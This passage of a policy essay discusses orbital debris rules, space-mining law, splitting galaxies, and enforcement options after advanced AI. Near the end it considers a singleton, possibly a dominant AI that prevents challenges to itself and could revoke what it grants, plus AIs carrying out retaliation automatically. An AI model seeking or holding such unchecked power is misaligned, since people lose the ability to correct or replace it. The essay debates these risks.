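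The ITU tries to prevent hoarding with deadlines. Under rules from 2019, the owner of a large fleet must have one satellite working within seven years of filing, a tenth of the fleet after nine, half after twelve and all of it after fourteen. Owners who miss a deadline have to shrink their claim. The FCC's deadlines for Starmind follow the same pattern:

| Deadline | Satellites that must be working |
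|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

Such deadlines free up frequencies that nobody uses, but they also reward companies for launching more satellites sooner. The Homestead Act had a similar effect by giving land to settlers who occupied and farmed it. Personal AIs could prepare filings for almost nothing, but only governments can submit them, so a flood of claims would need at least one willing government.

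### Rules before and after the rush

Some rules for orbit came before the rush, but they were either voluntary or not meant to prevent collisions. The ITU was allocating frequencies decades before Starlink, to prevent radio interference. The first international guidelines on debris appeared in 2002, 24 years after Kessler and Cour-Palais's warning, and were voluntary. The FCC adopted its five-year rule in 2022, when the CRASH Clock had fallen from 164 days to less than a month. ESA adopted the same limit for its own missions a year later.

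Orbital data centres offer a chance to do better, because hardly any exist yet. The FCC has told SpaceX to report twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often they had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. It can still refuse the debris plan for the four higher bands. But the FCC controls only companies that need an American licence, and nobody has set a combined limit for all fleets.

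In Rao and colleagues' model, the industry would be worth about $300 billion less in 2040 if the fee had begun in 2025 rather than 2020. If it begins in 2035, the loss will be about $700 billion. Satellite operators, unlike settlers on their way to another galaxy, stay within reach of the law, so a fee introduced late could still lead them to bring working satellites down. It could not bring down the fragments at 800 km, because they have no engines and most have no identifiable owner.

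## What rules and what authority would prevent the losses

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which stops countries from owning orbits, also covers the Moon, the asteroids and everything beyond them. Under Article II, no country can acquire any part of space by claiming, using or occupying it. But the treaty does not settle who owns material once somebody has removed it, and it sets no limit on how much anyone may remove. Hardly anyone mines in space now, but these gaps would matter a great deal if people's AIs could build whole industries there.

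### The law in 2026

Some countries have decided the question of ownership for themselves. A US law of 2015 lets American companies own what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. The IISL, an association of space lawyers, says in *Space Resources* that such laws do not amount to a claim of sovereignty. Supporters compare them to mining laws on Earth, under which a miner can own ore without owning the land. Luxembourg's Council of State rejected this comparison, according to Badreddine (2025) in *Space Resource Exploitation*. A government can grant rights to ore in its own territory because it is sovereign there, but no government is sovereign over an asteroid. The Council concluded that the treaty leaves the matter open.

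Countries have not agreed on this either. The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched in 2020 and more than fifty countries have signed, state that extracting a resource is not in itself a claim to territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of humankind and calls for an international system to share the benefits. The United States, Russia and China never ratified it, and the Orange County Bar Association's *Lunar Space Resource Utilization* (2025) notes that its members have not built such a system.

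A United Nations working group is looking for principles that everyone can accept. Its chair, Steven Freeland, reported in April 2026 that the group hoped to reach consensus by 2027, according to a transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A new draft came out in September, and Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks it may become the foundation of international law on space resources, though the principles are not binding. Members were still divided in October 2025 over a clause that would have adopted the Artemis view of extraction, as Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows.

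Even if every country accepted that clause, it would settle only who owns what a miner has dug up. Suppose a company's robots turn asteroids into solar collectors and use the power to make more of them. Once they capture a thousandth of the Sun's light, the company has about 19 billion times as much power as the world uses today. If its fleet doubles every year and a rival starts an identical fleet five years later, the company's fleet stays 32 times as large, and the company owns 97% of the collectors once all the sunlight is captured. It could also build closer to the Sun and shade the rival's collectors. It is hard to say which rule the company would have broken, because it would have claimed no territory.

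A five-year lead may be unrealistic, because everyone with the technology would want to start at once. A one-month lead would give the first company only 51%. But several writers expect whoever comes first to take most of what there is. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), quote William MacAskill's prediction that space will probably be divided by "seizers keepers", with countries or companies keeping indefinitely whatever they grab first.

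### How much each person would get

Governments could instead divide the reachable universe before anyone sets out. Toby Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. An equal split among 8.2 billion people would give each person about 2.4 galaxies, or 240 billion stars. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach fewer galaxies, enough to give each person half a galaxy.

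*If the stars were given out today* divides them by present wealth. The world's wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022, so a galaxy would cost $22,500 and a dollar would buy 4.4 million stars. Applied to today's population, its figures give roughly these shares:

| Wealth | Share of people | Share of wealth | Galaxies per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.03 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 0.7 |
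| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 5.9 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 77 |

The 26 people with more than $50 billion would get around 5 million galaxies each. Even someone in the poorest group would own about 3 billion stars. If they value stars logarithmically, like the first person in the earlier comparison, this is worth 83% as much to them as an equal share of 2.4 galaxies. If they value stars linearly, it is worth little more than 1% as much.

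An equal division among people alive today also leaves out everyone born later. If trustees set aside equal shares for another 100 billion people, each person would get less than a fifth of a galaxy.

How shares are handed out also matters. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares auctions with equal grants. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all the work humans do.) Radio frequencies are a precedent for auctioning things that nobody has ever owned. People laughed at the first serious proposal to auction them, but the first auction in the United States raised more than $600 million, and later ones raised tens of billions. An auction of stars held today would divide them roughly as the table shows.

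Equal grants can quickly become unequal. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders ended up with most of the assets. Forethought suggests that a law could stop people from committing more than, say, a tenth of their future claim in early deals. Governments could also ban all trade in these claims, but that would prevent people from swapping galaxies when both sides would benefit.

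### Why the rules have to come before departure

Dividing up the galaxies has little effect if nobody can enforce the division. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what happens in deep space when the law pursues criminals or a powerful group tries to restrain a weaker one. They assume that settlers can turn any new material into more factories, which makes it fairly easy for any group of reasonable size to escape or to launch a mass expansion to claim as much as possible.

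The arithmetic of a chase shows why. If fugitives leave at speed *v*<sub>f</sub> and pursuers follow *d* years later at a higher speed *v*<sub>p</sub>, the pursuers catch up after

*t* = *d* × *v*<sub>p</sub> / (*v*<sub>p</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>)

years, counted from the fugitives' departure. For pursuers who leave ten years late, this gives:

| Fugitives' speed | Pursuers' speed | Years until they catch up | Light years from home |
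|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 0.9*c* | 22.5 | 11 |
| 0.9*c* | 0.99*c* | 110 | 99 |
| 0.99*c* | 0.999*c* | 1,110 | 1,099 |
| 0.999*c* | 0.999*c* | Never | – |

Fugitives who fly at the highest speed a probe can survive are safe until they stop. If their factories doubled every year after landing, they would have about a thousand times as many by the time pursuers arrived ten years later.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that a mass expansion could prevent escape. A law-abiding majority with more resources could therefore avoid having to chase rule-breakers by getting everywhere first, leaving them nowhere to go. But the majority would have to settle the universe in a hurry, which many people would want the rules to prevent.

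Rules made early have the opposite weakness, which is that the people who write them know very little. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* recommends that major new institutions expire unless members reauthorise them. Its model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and its members started to negotiate permanent ones after five years. Such an expiry rule would suit an authority over asteroids and sunlight, but not one over distant galaxies. If people expanded at nearly the speed of light, most settlers could never get a message home, so they could receive new rules but not vote on them.

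### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper's main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, whether or not anyone preferred that life.

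Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid such a future without at least one of these:

- a world government that bans practices that give an advantage but that people don't want;
- coordination between separate powers that is strong enough to do the same;
- such a strong advantage for defence that people can ignore competitors.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three fail, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones fail should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To put it below 1%, they would have to give each about a 78% chance. Assadi uses these calculations to show how confident an optimist must be, and does not defend any particular number.

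The bound may be too pessimistic about space, where Shulman's patient settlers would lose almost nothing by competing as hard as everyone else. The bound also leaves out losses that have little to do with selection. A defence strong enough to protect a star from invaders would not protect the atmosphere from eight billion careless users, or anyone from vacuum decay.

### Property, markets and votes

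Goldstein and Salib argue that the world already has the institutions it needs. They want markets to allocate the resources of the far future, and democratic governments to correct the markets' failures. They expect that common ownership of space would lead to overuse and leave little incentive to develop it. If everyone instead owned a tiny piece, anybody who needed a large area would face countless hold-outs. They prefer clear individual claims of medium size, even if those claims went to whoever arrived first.

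They do not expect early owners to stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners can sell to people with better uses for a resource. If they hold out for a higher price, someone may invent a substitute, and governments can break up companies that grow too powerful.

Elections push leaders towards spending that helps everyone. Suppose a ruler of 1,000 people has 1,000 units to spend and could use them to buy clean air worth 5 units to each person. A dictator who needs only ten supporters can win them over more easily by giving each of them 100 units instead. A leader who needs 501 votes could give each supporter only about 2, so clean air would win more support. Personal AIs could ruin this incentive if they voted, because the rich could buy millions of them. Goldstein and Salib suggest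 denying the vote to any AI that does a particular person's bidding, since it would only duplicate that person's vote.

This arrangement leaves individuals the most freedom. Each AI could use its principal's property however the principal liked, subject to taxes and to lawsuits from those it harmed. It works best for nearby shared resources. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to measure harm more accurately, which would help governments set pollution taxes. They also note that very few harms affect everybody everywhere.

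The weak point is "seizers keepers", the rule that a claim belongs to whoever arrives first. Like the Homestead Act, it gives everyone a reason to hurry, so the waste occurs before there is any property to protect. Assigning claims in advance could avoid this, but whoever assigned them would need authority over everyone able to launch. The comparison with Standard Oil also offers limited reassurance, because American courts had authority over the company and customers could eventually use other fuels, whereas nobody can invent a substitute for matter and energy.

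Owners with linear preferences would also have little reason to sell their galaxies. Goldstein and Salib reply that even these owners could gain by specialising and trading. One civilisation might study propulsion while another studied how to turn matter into computers, and both would reach more galaxies and use them better. But such trades would probably leave most of the galaxies with whoever had seized them.

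### Deals made before anyone is ahead

Two rivals who don't know which of them will win have a reason to share that disappears once they find out. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1. Both have logarithmic preferences, so for a country with a probability *p* of winning, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed

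*g* = 10,000<sup>*p*</sup>

units. At even odds, *g* is only 100, while an equal split would give each country 5,000. The table shows what happens as one country pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | What the gamble is worth to the leader | What it is worth to the other | Would the leader accept an equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes |
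| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | No |

At 99%, the leader would still accept a deal, but only one that gave it more than nine-tenths of everything. Both countries can therefore expect to gain most by signing early.

The argument depends on their preferences. A country with linear preferences would value the gamble at even odds at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than its half of the deal, so it would have no reason to sign unless the contest itself would destroy something. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that many people would come to hold linear views after reflecting with AI's help. If leaders did, this kind of deal would become harder to make.

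Whoever later pulls ahead will be tempted to break the deal. One remedy is for both countries to grow at the same pace, watch each other and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if neither can win through a single breach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. The two countries could also hand retaliation over to AIs that would carry it out even when it no longer served any purpose, or jointly build an AI-run force that enforces the terms on both. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but concedes that a country might secretly develop what it needed to break away, and that leaders might not trust such strange and untested systems.

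Deals with an expiry date limit the harm from a mistake. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But as a deal's expiry date approaches, both sides may race to strengthen their position for the next negotiation.

How much each person could direct would depend on their government. If the United States and China each took 10 billion galaxies and shared them equally among their citizens, an American would get about 29 and a Chinese citizen about 7. The other four-fifths of humanity would get none, and would have the same reason to object as the loser of the original gamble. They might also leave without permission, since Armstrong and colleagues think escape is easy for any group of reasonable size.

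Readers offered several alternatives in the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, by Forethought and finm (2026). OscarD feared that two camps in space might go to war or burn what they were competing for, and preferred a single superintelligence that both countries would build and influence. Michael Dickens wanted the countries to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser successors to work out a fair exchange. The parties would then avoid setting detailed terms while they know too little, but they would have to trust whoever interpreted the principles.

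### Limits inside every AI

Laws are harder to enforce at a distance because police have to travel, but a limit built into a probe's goals applies wherever the probe goes. Goldstein and Salib mention laws that would restrict how fast AIs copy themselves or require every new AI to hold basic liberal values. They have elections in mind, but the same method could put common limits into everyone's AI and every probe those AIs build. Each AI would still serve one person, but it would refuse, for example, to land at a star that already has an owner or to run an experiment that might trigger vacuum decay.

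Simple limits could prevent large losses. In the worst case described earlier, a race in short hops burns about 97% of everything within reach. If every probe had to leave 99% of each galaxy intact, settlers could burn at most 1%, however many hops they made. Assadi gives reasons to think AIs could follow such rules for a very long time. AIs need not age or die, and their makers could reset them if their goals drifted.

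Individuals would keep control of almost everything the limits did not cover. Most people would hardly notice a ban on burning galaxies, while a limit on energy use per person would affect them every day.

Each principal would gain by removing the limits from their own AI while everyone else's stayed in place. If 99.9999% of 8.2 billion people complied, 8,200 would not. That many careless people would do little damage to the atmosphere, but they could matter a great deal in a race for the stars, where Hanson thought one or two determined groups might be enough over many generations. They could matter even more if the risk were vacuum decay. Somebody would therefore have to inspect every launch site and everyone able to build an AI from scratch. A few exceptions are less dangerous if defence is strong, because cheats could then keep only what they reached first.

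People would also have to know in advance what to forbid. Any loophole in the rules would spread with them to every galaxy, and rules that were too strict could stop settlers from responding to a danger that nobody on Earth had imagined.

### A single authority

OscarD's joint superintelligence would be close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single highest-level decision-making authority that can prevent challenges to itself. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argued that competition might slowly replace beings who enjoy their lives with others that only work and may not even be conscious. A singleton could prevent this, for instance by taxing whatever succeeds in competition but has no value in itself, and subsidising what people value. It would have to act before the beings that only work became too powerful to control.

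Bostrom's "What is a Singleton?" (2006) counts a democratic world government as a singleton, along with a dominant AI or a set of moral rules strong enough to enforce itself. This broad definition matters between galaxies, where no government could manage by giving orders. A central authority could control a settlement a billion light years away only through the AIs it sent there, so at that distance a singleton is nearly the same as a set of limits built into those AIs. They differ in who can change the limits before the probes leave.

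The best argument for a singleton is that it would end the contest for galaxies, so nobody would use up one galaxy's resources to win another. It could also tax pollution everywhere, limit the number of satellites, and give every person a fair share of the galaxies, with an AI to manage that share.

But nobody could hold a singleton to that promise. Goldstein and Salib describe a similar problem between rich and poor. When a revolt threatens, the rich offer to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to take it back once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the offer believable because the vote is hard to take back. A singleton could take back anything it granted, so individuals would direct only as much as it continued to allow. A constitution could divide that power among several branches, but the branches would have to remain able to stop each other without splitting into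 rivals.

### What each would prevent

The next table sets these arrangements against the main losses, assuming that each works about as well as its supporters hope:

| | Damage to the air and orbits | Racing between stars | War | A disaster such as vacuum decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property and votes | Prevents most, through taxes and courts | Prevents it only if someone assigns claims first | Prevents it within reach of the courts | Does little |
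| Early deals | Prevent it if the terms cover it | Prevent it among those who sign | Prevent it among those who sign | Help if signatories control their own people |
| Built-in limits | Prevent harms that people foresaw | Prevent most if nearly every probe has them | Prevent most if nearly every probe has them | Reduce the risk, but one exception is enough |
| Single authority | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it after gaining full control | Reduces the risk if it can watch every settlement |

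The single authority does best in every column, but the table leaves out the damage that authority could cause. Trying to create one could also start a war, because every country would care who ran it.

### Tyranny, stagnation and permanent error

Carlsmith wants to stop locust-like values from winning, but warns that any authority powerful enough to do so could become a tyranny, halt progress, or make a mistake permanent.

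A singleton is the most obvious route to tyranny, but not the only one. Whoever captured the joint force behind an early deal would control both countries, and whoever wrote the limits for every AI could secretly add a few of their own. Even a world of small, independent settlements could be oppressive. *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* argues that people in space will depend on one another so heavily for safety that others will have strong means to control them, and that the laws needed to protect their freedom may themselves become despotic. That argument concerns people who need air, but settlers who lived as software would depend instead on whoever ran the computers.

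Any plan that asks people to wait risks stagnation. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing by just 3% a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years. They doubt that anyone could hold a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, without blocking this growth, and suspect it would take illiberal laws. But a ban on leaving the solar system would still allow a lot of growth inside it, and waiting a thousand years would put almost none of the universe out of reach. Bans on new ideas, new kinds of AI or unusual ways of life would do much more harm, and an authority looking for locust-like values might be tempted to impose all of them.

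A permanent mistake can be far worse than a temporary one. Suppose a government has a 1% chance in any century of turning disastrous. If people can always replace it after about a century, they will spend roughly 1% of their history under disastrous rule. If they can never replace it, the chance that they are permanently under disastrous rule reaches 63% after a hundred centuries. In the past, rulers died and their successors often disagreed with them, but AIs could keep a government's goals unchanged for as long as it lasted.

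Goldstein and Salib use an invented example to show how much weight this should get. A small group that seized power with good intentions might have a 20% chance of creating a future worth half of the best possible one, for an expected value of 10% of the best. If ordinary liberal institutions would reliably achieve 45%, they are the much better choice, and the group would need a more than 90% chance of success to beat them. Someone who expected unrestrained competition to destroy nearly everything would put the liberal figure far below 45% and might reach the opposite conclusion.

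Much therefore depends on how many decisions the rules take from individuals, and on whether later generations can get them back. A permanent ban on experiments that could destroy every galaxy would barely restrict anyone and would do little harm if it were mistaken, but a permanent rule about what people may do with their own galaxies could do enormous harm if it were wrong. Limits on pollution, satellites and sunlight can change as people learn more, because everyone affected is still close enough to vote on them.
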